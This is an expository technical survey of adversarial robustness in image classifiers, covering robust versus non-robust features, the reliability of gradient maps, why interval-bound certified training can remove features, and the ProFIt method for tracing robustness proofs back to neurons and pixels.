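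The 2018 paper also introduced the comparison of gradient maps that the proof studies took up. In experiments they called exploratory, Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The maps of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of PGD-trained networks followed the edges of the object. They reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them comes closer to human vision. This is a reason to expect robust networks to drop features that people can't see, but they could also drop some that people use.

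### Datasets with and without robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this picture into definitions. For labels of +1 and −1, and a feature f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, f is useful if the left-hand condition holds for some ρ > 0 and robust if the right-hand one holds for some γ > 0:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

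The minimum is over all changes δ that the attacker may make. A feature is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label on clean data and an attacker can reverse the correlation, as with the average of the weak numbers. Under these definitions, a "robust feature" must also predict the label, so the patch in BlockMNIST wouldn't count. Neither condition depends on whether a person would find the feature meaningful.

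To test whether real data contain both kinds, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10. Their radius limits the total change to an image (the square root of the summed squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel. A total of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps.

They trained a network with PGD at this radius. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as the first in the layer before the output. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. The result carries the features that the robust network uses, while anything else in it has nothing to do with the label. They called this the robust dataset, and as a control they built a non-robust one in the same way from an ordinary network. New networks trained on these sets gave the following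 results on the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Under attack, total change 0.25 | Under attack, total change 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | PGD | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produces a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends partly on which features the data contain. This network is still much less robust than the PGD-trained one.

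Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own to classify images. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every label in the new set is wrong. When they picked the wrong classes at random, a network trained on the set classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly. When they instead used the next class in the list, the figure was 43.7%. The second result is stronger evidence, because the visible features then point consistently to the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would score close to zero.

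*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on medical images. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still uses the same distinction in its synthetic data, which has a few strong robust features and many weak non-robust ones.

### What later work disputed

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. Only 0.8% of them fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of PGD attacks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his attacks, the new network scored 2.5% on the true labels, against 23.7% with PGD, so these perturbations contained nothing useful to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas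 and colleagues (2019) replied to Nakkiran and other critics, agreeing that bugs exist and saying they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He points out that for any robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on other inputs. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under this definition, and which of them matter depends on what networks tend to learn.

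Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong. The network still learned to classify real test images, and Wallace concluded that the relabelling result is one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a model's errors also reflect features it has learned. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on a green background as a frog, and a network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness under other ways of training.

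These objections don't refute the main finding that ordinary networks use predictive patterns people can't see and that PGD training reduces their reliance on them. But the experiments don't show that a robust feature is necessarily meaningful, as Engstrom and colleagues' frog example illustrates.

### Object pixels and background pixels

Banerjee and colleagues judge whether the features in a robustness proof are meaningful by their location in the image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they count pixels on the object as important and background pixels as spurious. They then make a gradient map for the most important part of each proof and judge by eye whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object.

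The rule correctly marks the usual example of a spurious feature, water behind a ship, because water helps to predict "ship" but doesn't make something a ship. But a large area of strong blue easily survives a change of eight brightness steps, so requiring robustness doesn't push either adversarial or certified training to drop it. Robust training can be expected to filter out spurious features only where they are fragile.

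The rule fails when blank space is meaningful. A 3 differs from an 8 in having gaps on its left side, and a person relies on those gaps to read it as a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST 8 into a 3 by removing part of its outline, and a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A network that correctly checks whether the gaps are empty would be penalized under the rule because its gradient map would highlight background. A network that ignored the gaps would have a tidier map but could miss the change from 3 to 8, a failure that Tramèr and colleagues link to "overly-robust" features.

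The rule generally fits MNIST poorly. The background is plain black, so a background pixel can show only the absence of ink, which is sometimes essential and sometimes useless, as in the corners of the image. The rule makes more sense for CIFAR-10, where backgrounds such as water or grass have content of their own.

Suppose two digits differ only in a faint stroke of brightness s on a black background. An attacker can dim the stroke to s − ε in one image and brighten the corresponding empty pixels to ε in the other. If s is at most 2ε, the attacker can make the two images identical, so no classifier can be robust on both. The stroke is meaningful, but any network that is robust at radius ε has to ignore it. The cutoff is a brightness of 0.2 at radius 0.1 and 0.6 at radius 0.3.

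The robustness requirement is enough to explain why a certified network ignores a stroke below the cutoff, so only losses above the cutoff need another explanation. Banerjee and colleagues' robust MNIST networks were trained at a radius of 0.1, which puts the cutoff at 0.2. Most ink is well above that, so faintness explains few losses apart from those at the grey edges of strokes. Their CIFAR-10 networks were trained at a radius of 8/255, which puts the cutoff at 16 brightness steps, and much of the detail in fur, feathers or shadow may fall below that.

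Finally, the location of a network's gradients doesn't identify the feature it uses. If a texture too faint for a person to see covers a cat's fur, a network that relies on that texture will have a gradient map concentrated on the cat.

| Feature | Predicts the label | Survives changes within ε | A person would use it | Verdict of the object/background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main strokes of a digit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Meaningful, correctly |
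| Gaps on the left of a 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spurious, wrongly |
| Stroke fainter than 2ε | Yes | No | Yes | Meaningful, but unusable for a robust network |
| Water behind a ship | Yes | Usually | No | Spurious, correctly |
| Invisible texture on a cat | Yes | No | No | Meaningful, wrongly |

### What a gradient map can show

A gradient map gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes as each pixel becomes brighter. For a linear classifier, the map is the weights, and it describes the classifier completely. For a deep network, it describes the network's response to very small changes to one image.

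A blank region in the map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores that region. On the flat side of the toy network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where PGD got stuck, the map would be blank, yet raising both inputs to 1 takes the output from 2 to 0. Certified networks are easier to interpret within the ball, because so few of their neurons switch there that they are nearly linear, and the gradient should predict the effect of most changes. But a network might still respond strongly to the removal of a whole stroke, which is a change far outside the ball.

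People are also easily persuaded by maps that look right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which has no access to any network, produces pictures very similar to some popular saliency maps (images of pixel importance). They proposed two tests, one that replaces the network's weights with random values and one that trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Plain gradients passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the random-weights test to check a new method.

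Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave misleading maps on MNIST in particular. The background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there too, and the digit shows through regardless of what the network has learned. Such a map can't highlight the gaps in a 3. Banerjee and colleagues' maps avoid this fault because they don't multiply by the image. However, their maps trace a verifier's bounds, whereas Adebayo and colleagues tested maps of class scores.

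These tests are a fairly weak check on saliency maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks designed to remove this effect. It also notes that the correct map is unknown. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction, because the margins stay the same. Maps of the loss or of a margin don't have this weakness, so it matters which quantity a study plots.

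Shah and colleagues tested gradient maps on BlockMNIST, where each image contains a digit and an uninformative patch, so the maps can be checked against a known answer. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch almost never changed their predictions, so they clearly weren't using it. Their gradient maps still highlighted the patch as well as the digit. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the others, and the maps marked both positions. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the maps no longer highlighted the patch. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit in both cases.

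They found the same contrast in photographs. They ranked pixels by gradient size, kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked share of each image, and retrained a network on what remained. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. The highest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy for adversarially trained networks.

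When an ordinary network's gradient map is scattered over the background and a PGD-trained network's map is concentrated on the object, the two networks may differ less in the features they use than the maps suggest. Part of the difference could come from how well a gradient map describes each network. Shah and colleagues did not test certified networks, so it is unclear how far gradient maps of those networks can be trusted.

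## Why training on interval bounds can remove features

If certified training discards features that a person would use, the looseness of interval bounds is the natural suspect. The case against it has four steps:

1. Training against worst-case changes makes a network drop any feature too faint to survive them.
2. IBP overstates how far a network's outputs can move, because it treats connected neurons as independent.
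3. Training on IBP's bounds changes the weights until the overstatement is small.
4. Some of those changes remove features that a person would use and that no attack within the radius could erase.

Faint features disappear under adversarial training too, so looseness has to account for any difference between the two methods.

### One layer, where the methods agree

Consider a network with a single linear layer, whose margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. As with the classifier of 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, the worst change moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so the worst-case margin is

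$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} w\cdot x' \;=\; w\cdot x - \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. IBP gives exactly this number, since the half-width that Kaulen and colleagues write as |W|ε is the same sum. PGD reaches it as well, given enough steps, because the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball.

Suppose ε is 0.3 and the network tells two classes apart by two pixels. Each pixel is measured from the midpoint between its values in the two classes. One lies on a bold stroke and is white in one class and black in the other, so it is always 0.5 from its midpoint. The other lies on a faint stroke of brightness 0.4 that appears in only one class, so it is always 0.2 from its midpoint.

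Each unit of weight on the bold pixel adds 0.5 to the clean margin and lets the attacker subtract 0.3, so the worst-case margin rises by 0.2. Each unit of weight on the faint pixel adds 0.2 and lets the attacker subtract 0.3, so the worst-case margin falls by 0.1. With a weight of 1 on each pixel, the clean margin is 0.7 and the worst-case margin is 0.1. Removing the weight on the faint pixel lowers the clean margin to 0.5 but raises the worst-case margin to 0.2.

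Adversarial training and IBP training compute the same loss here, so both reduce the faint pixel's weight to zero. The pixel differs by 0.4 between the classes, which is below the 2ε cutoff of 0.6 from the previous section. Robust networks lose some of their clean accuracy this way, and a tighter bound would not recover it.

### Two layers, where looseness begins

Now let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of two strokes, and let a network with two hidden units compute

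h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, A = h₁ + h₂, B = h₁ − h₂.

Output A equals 2x₁ and output B equals 2x₂, so each output depends on only one stroke, even though both hidden units mix the two strokes. For the image (0.3, 0) with ε = 0.2, the first stroke can vary from 0.1 to 0.5, so A can vary from 0.2 to 1.0. If A is the margin, the network is robust on this image.

IBP bounds each hidden unit between −0.1 and 0.7 and adds the two intervals, which gives a range of −0.2 to 1.4 for A. A can't reach −0.2, because h₁ is −0.1 only when x₂ is −0.2, and h₂ is −0.1 only when x₂ is +0.2. IBP therefore fails to certify an image that is robust. The ReLUs don't cause the loose bound, because adding 1 to both hidden units would keep them active throughout the ball and leave the bound just as loose.

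Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the ratio of the true width to the IBP width propagation tightness. For a network with two linear layers it is

$$\tau = \frac{|W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon}$$

computed separately for each output. The numerator multiplies the weight matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel before the absolute value. The denominator takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels. For output A the true width is 0.8 and the IBP width is 1.6, which makes the tightness 1/2.

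Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact for such a network only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them have the same sign. The example breaks this rule because x₂ reaches A with a weight of +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂. Under this rule, a designer of a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights could freely choose only 199 of the 10,000 signs that relate inputs to outputs. The only way to avoid this limit is to set some weights to zero, which removes connections.

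### Two ways to tighten the bound

Suppose the hidden units in the example are h₁ = ax₁ + bx₂ and h₂ = ax₁ − bx₂, where a and b set how strongly they depend on x₁ and x₂. The true minimum of A is 0.2a for any b, but IBP's lower bound is 0.2a − 0.4b. Adversarial training therefore raises a without changing b, while IBP training also lowers b. Output B is 2bx₂, so it shrinks as b falls.

If b falls to zero, the bound on A becomes exact, but B is always 0. In an image where x₂ is 0.3, the original network's B stays above 0.2 throughout the ball, so no attack could have hidden the second stroke. The network has lost a robust feature only because the bound was loose, which is the possibility described in the fourth step of the argument.

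The other way to tighten the bound is to give each input its own hidden unit, and this loses nothing.

| Hidden units | Outputs | True range of A | IBP range of A | What B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | A = h₁ + h₂, B = h₁ − h₂ | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.4 | 2x₂ |
| x₁ and x₁ | A = h₁ + h₂, B = h₁ − h₂ | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | Always 0 |
| 2x₁ and 2x₂ | A = h₁, B = h₂ | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 2x₂ |

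IBP training can remove the second stroke even when the network needs it. Suppose the training set also contains a second image, (0, 0.3), whose margin is B. IBP's bounds for the two images are 0.2a − 0.4b and 0.2b − 0.4a. Starting from a = b = 1, raising either strength adds 0.2 to one bound and takes 0.4 off the other, so IBP training shrinks both strengths towards zero and the network stops telling the images apart. The true worst-case margins are 0.2a and 0.2b, so adversarial training raises both strengths. With one unit per input, IBP's bound would be 0.2 for both images and IBP training would keep both strokes. Whether the network loses both features or neither because of the looseness depends on whether training can reach that arrangement, which it cannot do here as long as a and b are the only adjustable weights.

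Separate units use up capacity. A network normally needs far fewer hidden units than pixels, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Mao and colleagues calculated how intervals grow when one layer compresses data that vary in k directions into k hidden units and the next layer reconstructs the data. Each image is reconstructed perfectly, but for images with very many pixels, IBP's intervals grow on average by a factor of about 0.64k. With k = 100, a radius of 0.01 becomes 0.64, and even the tightest possible intervals grow about eightfold. The intervals don't grow if the layer has one unit per pixel and each unit copies its pixel.

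### How tight trained networks are

The toy network shows that looseness can remove a robust feature. Tightness can help measure how strongly looseness pushes real networks to discard such features. A ReLU network is linear for a fixed set of active neurons, so Mao and colleagues compute the tightness ratio for the linear function that applies at each image. They checked this approximation against exact calculations on a small MNIST network. It was off by at most 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and by 2.2% at twice that radius.

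Before training, IBP's bounds are very loose. Their tightness is the width of the exact output interval divided by the width of IBP's interval. In a linear network with random weights, tightness falls with the inverse square root of the network's width and exponentially with its depth. Expected tightness is about 0.056 for two layers with 500 units between them and at most 0.0002 for six such layers, so IBP's intervals for the six-layer network are thousands of times too wide.

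Training on IBP bounds changes this drastically. The table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. Three of the methods combine attacks with provable bounds. COLT trains layer by layer with bounds tighter than IBP's, IBP-R adds a light IBP penalty to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to a small box around the image found by an attack. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

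| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

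At both radii, the tighter a method makes the network, the lower its clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues interpret this as an effect of regularisation, meaning anything in training that restricts a network to a narrower set of functions. They also proved, for linear networks and under fairly restrictive assumptions, that reducing the part of the IBP loss that comes from the radius increases tightness. They have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

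Adversarial training also tightens the bounds a little, although no bound appears in its loss. The PGD network's tightness is seven times higher at the larger radius. De Palma and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with more attack steps had a lower IBP loss. Even so, IBP's intervals for the PGD network at 8/255 are more than 100 times too wide.

The five methods in the table differ in many ways besides tightness, so comparing them can't prove that tightness causes the loss of accuracy. An experiment with SABR gives better evidence because it varies only λ, the size of SABR's small box as a share of the full ball. SABR is IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. At 2/255, lowering λ from 1 reduced tightness and raised both clean and certified accuracy, until tightness fell below 0.5 at about λ = 0.4. Mao and colleagues report in CTBENCH that,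 below some point, a further reduction raises clean accuracy but severely hurts certified accuracy.

Between λ = 1 and that point, IBP training over-regularises the network, restricting it more than provable robustness requires. The network is then worse on both measures. Over-regularisation depends on the radius, however. In the 2023 study, high tightness lowered the certified accuracy of a three-layer CIFAR-10 network at radii up to 0.005 and raised it at radii of 0.01 and above. The usual CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 and 8/255, are about 0.008 and 0.031.

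CTBENCH extends the comparison to more methods and to the larger seven-layer network. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by tightness, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the large radii this pattern did not hold, and networks with similar tightness could differ a lot in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of an attack loss and the IBP loss, is an extreme example at 2/255 of a network that is highly certifiable without being tight. IBP alone certifies 0.62% of test images for this network, while the branch-and-bound verifier certifies 64.41%, the highest share in the benchmark at that radius.

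### Depth and width

If a network needs separate units to keep its features, more units should help. Mao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, by training networks with 3 to 13 layers and half to 16 times the usual width. They scored each network on its training images to see how much the bounds stop it from fitting the data.

Widening the network steadily raised this score, with diminishing returns, while tightness gradually fell. Deepening it raised the score only up to seven layers. Beyond that, the score dropped and tightness rose again, which suggests that training used the extra layers to keep the intervals narrow.

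Doubling the width of the seven-layer network brought only small gains on test images. At 2/255, IBP's clean accuracy rose from 67.93% to 68.06% and its certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18%. At 8/255, its certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 is about 23 points below that of an ordinary network of the same type, so either a shortage of units isn't the main reason for the gap, or twice the usual width is still far too little. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the calculation above requires as many units as pixels.

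### Why not train on tighter bounds?

Training on tighter bounds has often led to worse networks, even though a tighter bound leaves less looseness for training to reduce and so should remove fewer features. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five kinds of bound on a small convolutional network for MNIST at radius 0.3, using the same bound for training and certification. On an ordinary network, IBP was the loosest of the five, and CROWN, which encloses neurons between straight lines in every layer, was the tightest. Training with IBP gave 86.8% certified accuracy, while training with CROWN gave 70.2%.

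This is a paradox because a tighter bound cannot be worse in principle. One of the five, hBox, certifies every image that IBP certifies, for any network. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best possible one for IBP. Yet on a fully connected MNIST network, hBox training reached 57.0% and IBP training reached 74.0%. Gradient descent must be failing to find the better networks, and Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons.

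Some bounds jump when a weight changes only slightly. Suppose an input t lies between −1 and 1 and a network computes max(0, t + w) + 1, where w is a weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN bounds the neuron from below with a line, and it switches to a different line when w passes zero. Its lower bound on the output is exactly 1 for w up to zero, then drops to about 0 just above it. The gradient below zero doesn't reflect this drop, so a training step can land in a region from which later steps do not recover.

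The second reason is that some bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way. When the first-layer weights shift, IBP's bounds change along straight segments, while CROWN's change as ratios of polynomials, with degree up to 60,000 in a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons each. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues derived the degree as an upper limit, so real networks may behave better, but they also observed jumps and strong curvature during training.

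IBP does well because its loss is easy to minimise, in spite of its loose bounds. In a further test on the convolutional MNIST network, every interval in front of a ReLU layer was widened by a fixed amount on each side. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 80.0% with 1 and 45.4% with 3. In another version, the widening jumped up and down as the weights changed, which made the bounds slightly tighter on average. A few jumps did no harm, but very frequent ones reduced certified accuracy at a widening of 1 to 57.0%.

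Tighter bounds can help when the training procedure limits these problems. Jovanović and colleagues note that the full CROWN-IBP method, which mixes its tighter bounds with IBP's during training, can often outperform IBP. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list earlier published results of 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, against 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. This is consistent with IBP's looseness causing part of the accuracy loss at small radii. But the size of the gain depends on tuning, and the two methods had almost the same clean accuracy in their own CTBENCH runs.

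### Neurons that IBP switches off

A third way to tighten a bound is to turn a neuron off throughout the ball. Its output is then exactly zero, so its interval has no width, whereas a neuron that is on passes its whole interval to the next layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, found that IBP training therefore pushes neurons towards being off, especially when the radius rises to its target quickly.

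In the two-stroke example, suppose the hidden units are ReLU neurons with 1 added to each, and training lowers the second unit until it is off. Apart from constants, A and B both become x₁ + x₂. IBP is now exact for both outputs, but the network can't distinguish the two strokes.

Shi and colleagues countered this with better initial weights, batch normalisation after every layer and two penalties applied while the radius was increasing, one for loose bounds and one for an imbalance between neurons that are on and neurons that are off. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these changes together raised the clean accuracy of IBP training from 42.92% to 48.28% and its certified accuracy from 30.57% to 34.42%, averaged over five runs. The balance penalty, added last, accounted for 1.4 points of the clean gain and 1.2 points of the certified gain. Idle neurons therefore seem to lower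 accuracy, though other faults in early IBP training lower it more.

CTBENCH complicates this picture. Its certified methods all use the remedies of Shi and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues counted the share of neurons that an unaltered image switches on. Ordinary training gives 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, left fewer neurons on than IBP did. They still scored better:

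| MNIST, radius 0.1 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% |

The gaps are small. Over three random seeds, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is within the noise, but its lead in clean accuracy and TAPS's lead on both measures exceed the noise. At radius 0.3 the relation reversed, and TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons on than IBP. EDAC, the stronger form of adversarial training, adapted similarly at the two radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the certified methods kept more neurons on. Mao and colleagues suggest that what matters is the ability to keep neurons on when the task needs them, which a simple count of active neurons can't measure.

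### From bounds and neurons to features

An inactive neuron does not necessarily mean that the network has lost a meaningful feature. A neuron that responds to the closed loops of an 8 should be inactive for a 1, and its inactivity is informative. A neuron that is inactive for every image may once have responded to a pattern no person can see. A network can also lose a feature while every neuron stays active, as happened with x₂ when both hidden units stopped depending on it.

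High tightness does not prove that a network has lost features either. The network with one unit per stroke has a tightness of 1 and keeps both strokes. High tightness only restricts the set of possible networks. Which features are lost depends on the data, the network's width and the path that training takes.

Accuracy gives firmer evidence that IBP training removes something useful. In CTBENCH at radius 2/255, the PGD network classifies 72.41% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack, while the IBP network classifies only 67.49% correctly with no attack at all. Unless much stronger attacks exist, the PGD network uses predictive features that survive changes within the radius and that the IBP network has lost. The comparison is inconclusive at 8/255, where the IBP network's clean accuracy is well above the PGD network's accuracy under attack. Accuracy also doesn't show which features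 were lost. They might be the outline of a wing, or a robust but spurious background such as the water behind a ship.

The four studies of tightness, training and inactive neurons described here measured bounds, neurons and accuracy, but not which parts of an image a network relies on. Banerjee and colleagues did examine this, but they compared whole training methods, which differ in more than tightness. A direct test would hold the radius fixed, vary only tightness with a setting such as SABR's λ, and train on images in which the experimenter has planted both meaningful and spurious features. If tightness does cause networks to lose features, removing a planted stroke that is bold enough to survive any attack should no longer change the output of the tighter networks.

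## How a robustness proof is traced back to pixels

Banerjee and colleagues start from the verifier's proof to find out which parts of an image a network relies on. The proof consists of limits on thousands of neurons, which a person can't read directly. Their method, ProFIt (Proof Interpretation Technique), first looks for a few neurons in the last hidden layer that are enough to keep the proof valid. It then makes an image of the pixels that affect the most important of these neurons. They called the method SuPFEx (Sufficient Proof Feature Extraction) in the first version of the paper, from January 2023.

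### Proof features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) introduced the idea of reading a network at its last hidden layer in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They treat everything up to that layer as a function that turns an image into a list of features, and the final layer as a weighted sum of those features. They fit a sparse final layer, in which most weights are zero. Banerjee and colleagues report that ten or fewer features were enough to maintain the accuracy of leading models.

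For a single image, each of these features is a number. A robustness proof covers every image in the ball, so Banerjee and colleagues replace the number with an interval. A neuron's proof feature is the interval [l, u] that the verifier computes as bounds on the neuron's output across the ball.

A looser verifier gives wider intervals for the same network, so proof features depend on the verifier as well as the network. They also depend on how the network is built, so two networks that return the same output for every input may have different proof features.

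The final layer turns these neurons into margins. Write hᵢ for the output of neuron i. The margin over one rival class is

$$z = b + \sum_i c_i h_i, \qquad c_i = C^T W[:,i]$$

W[:,i] holds the weights from neuron i to the ten logits, and C is a list with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. So cᵢ is neuron i's weight on the correct logit minus its weight on the rival's, and b is the same difference for the layer's constants. Because cᵢ depends on the rival, a neuron that matters a lot against one rival may hardly matter against another.

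Suppose the last hidden layer has four neurons and b is −0.5.

| Neuron | Weight cᵢ | Interval | Lowest contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

A verifier that uses only the intervals computes a lower bound on the margin of 2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. The bound is positive, so the network is provably robust against this rival.

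### Pruning and sufficient sets

Banerjee and colleagues prune a proof feature by setting all of its neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so that the output no longer depends on it. A non-empty set of proof features is sufficient if the same verifier can still prove the margin non-negative with all the others pruned. Pruning changes only the last layer's weights, so the features' intervals stay the same and only the sum computed from them changes.

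In the example, neuron 1 is sufficient on its own, because it gives a bound of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. With no neurons, the bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. Pruning neuron 2 raises the bound from 1.1 to 1.5, because this neuron counts in favour of the rival. A smaller set can give a higher bound than the whole layer, and a neuron left out of the set may still affect the margin.

In the first version, Banerjee and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient set, arguing that it could contain only essential neurons. They dropped this argument in the published version because, if b is already zero or more, the proof holds without any neurons, so the smallest set is empty and explains nothing. They instead look for a small sufficient set that also keeps the neurons with the most influence on the bound. These aims conflict, and an exhaustive search would be infeasible anyway, since a layer of 100 neurons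 has about 10³⁰ subsets.

### The priority of a neuron

A natural measure of a neuron's influence is how much pruning it changes the verifier's bound. This change depends on which other neurons remain, so Banerjee and colleagues define a neuron's priority as the largest change over all sufficient sets that contain it. There are too many such sets to check, but the change has a simple upper limit.

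Let Λ(S) be the verifier's lower bound on the margin when only the neurons in a set S remain, and suppose that pruning neuron i raises this bound. Among all the combinations of neuron outputs that the verifier considers possible, take the one at which the margin was lowest before pruning. At that point, pruning changes the margin by exactly cᵢhᵢ. The new lower bound can't be higher than the new margin there, so it has risen by at most |cᵢhᵢ|. If pruning lowers the bound instead, the same argument works from the lowest point after pruning. Since hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ,

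$$|\Lambda(S) - \Lambda(S \setminus \{i\})| \;\le\; |C^T W[:,i]| \cdot \max(|l_i|, |u_i|)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so it bounds the change for every set. Banerjee and colleagues use it as the priority in practice. Computing it takes one run of the verifier to get the intervals and one multiplication per neuron.

In the example, the formula gives the four neurons priorities of 3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, but pruning each one on its own from the full set changes the bound by 2, 0.4, 0 and 0. Neuron 3 therefore ranks above neuron 2 even though removing it does not change the bound. The formula uses the top of neuron 3's interval, where the neuron would help the margin most, but the proof has to allow for the bottom, where it contributes nothing.

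This caution is useful when the verifier also tracks how neurons move together, as α-CROWN, the verifier behind most of the published results, does. Suppose two neurons are always equal and range from 0 to 1, with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel to exactly 0, but if the neuron with weight 1 is removed, the total could be as low as −1. A proof can therefore depend on a neuron whose interval starts at zero, and the formula gives this neuron a priority of 1.

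Pruning several neurons changes the bound by at most the sum of their priorities, so if that sum is no larger than the proved margin, the remaining neurons must be sufficient. In the example, the priorities of neurons 2, 3 and 4 total 1.1, which equals the proved margin, so neuron 1 must be sufficient on its own.

### The halving algorithm

ProFIt sorts the neurons by priority and keeps two lists: neurons it has decided to keep, which is empty at first, and candidates, which at first contains every neuron. It then repeats the following steps:

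1. Take the half of the candidates with the highest priority and ask the verifier whether these, together with the neurons already kept, are sufficient.
2. If they are, discard the other half of the candidates.
3. If they aren't, keep the whole tested half for good and continue with the other half as the candidates.

In the example, the first call tests neurons 1 and 3. The bound is 1.5, so ProFIt discards neurons 2 and 4. The second call tests neuron 1 alone. The bound is again 1.5, so ProFIt discards neuron 3. The published pseudocode does not specify how to halve a single candidate, but the natural way to finish is to test the proof without it. Without neuron 1 the bound is −0.5, so ProFIt keeps neuron 1 and returns it.

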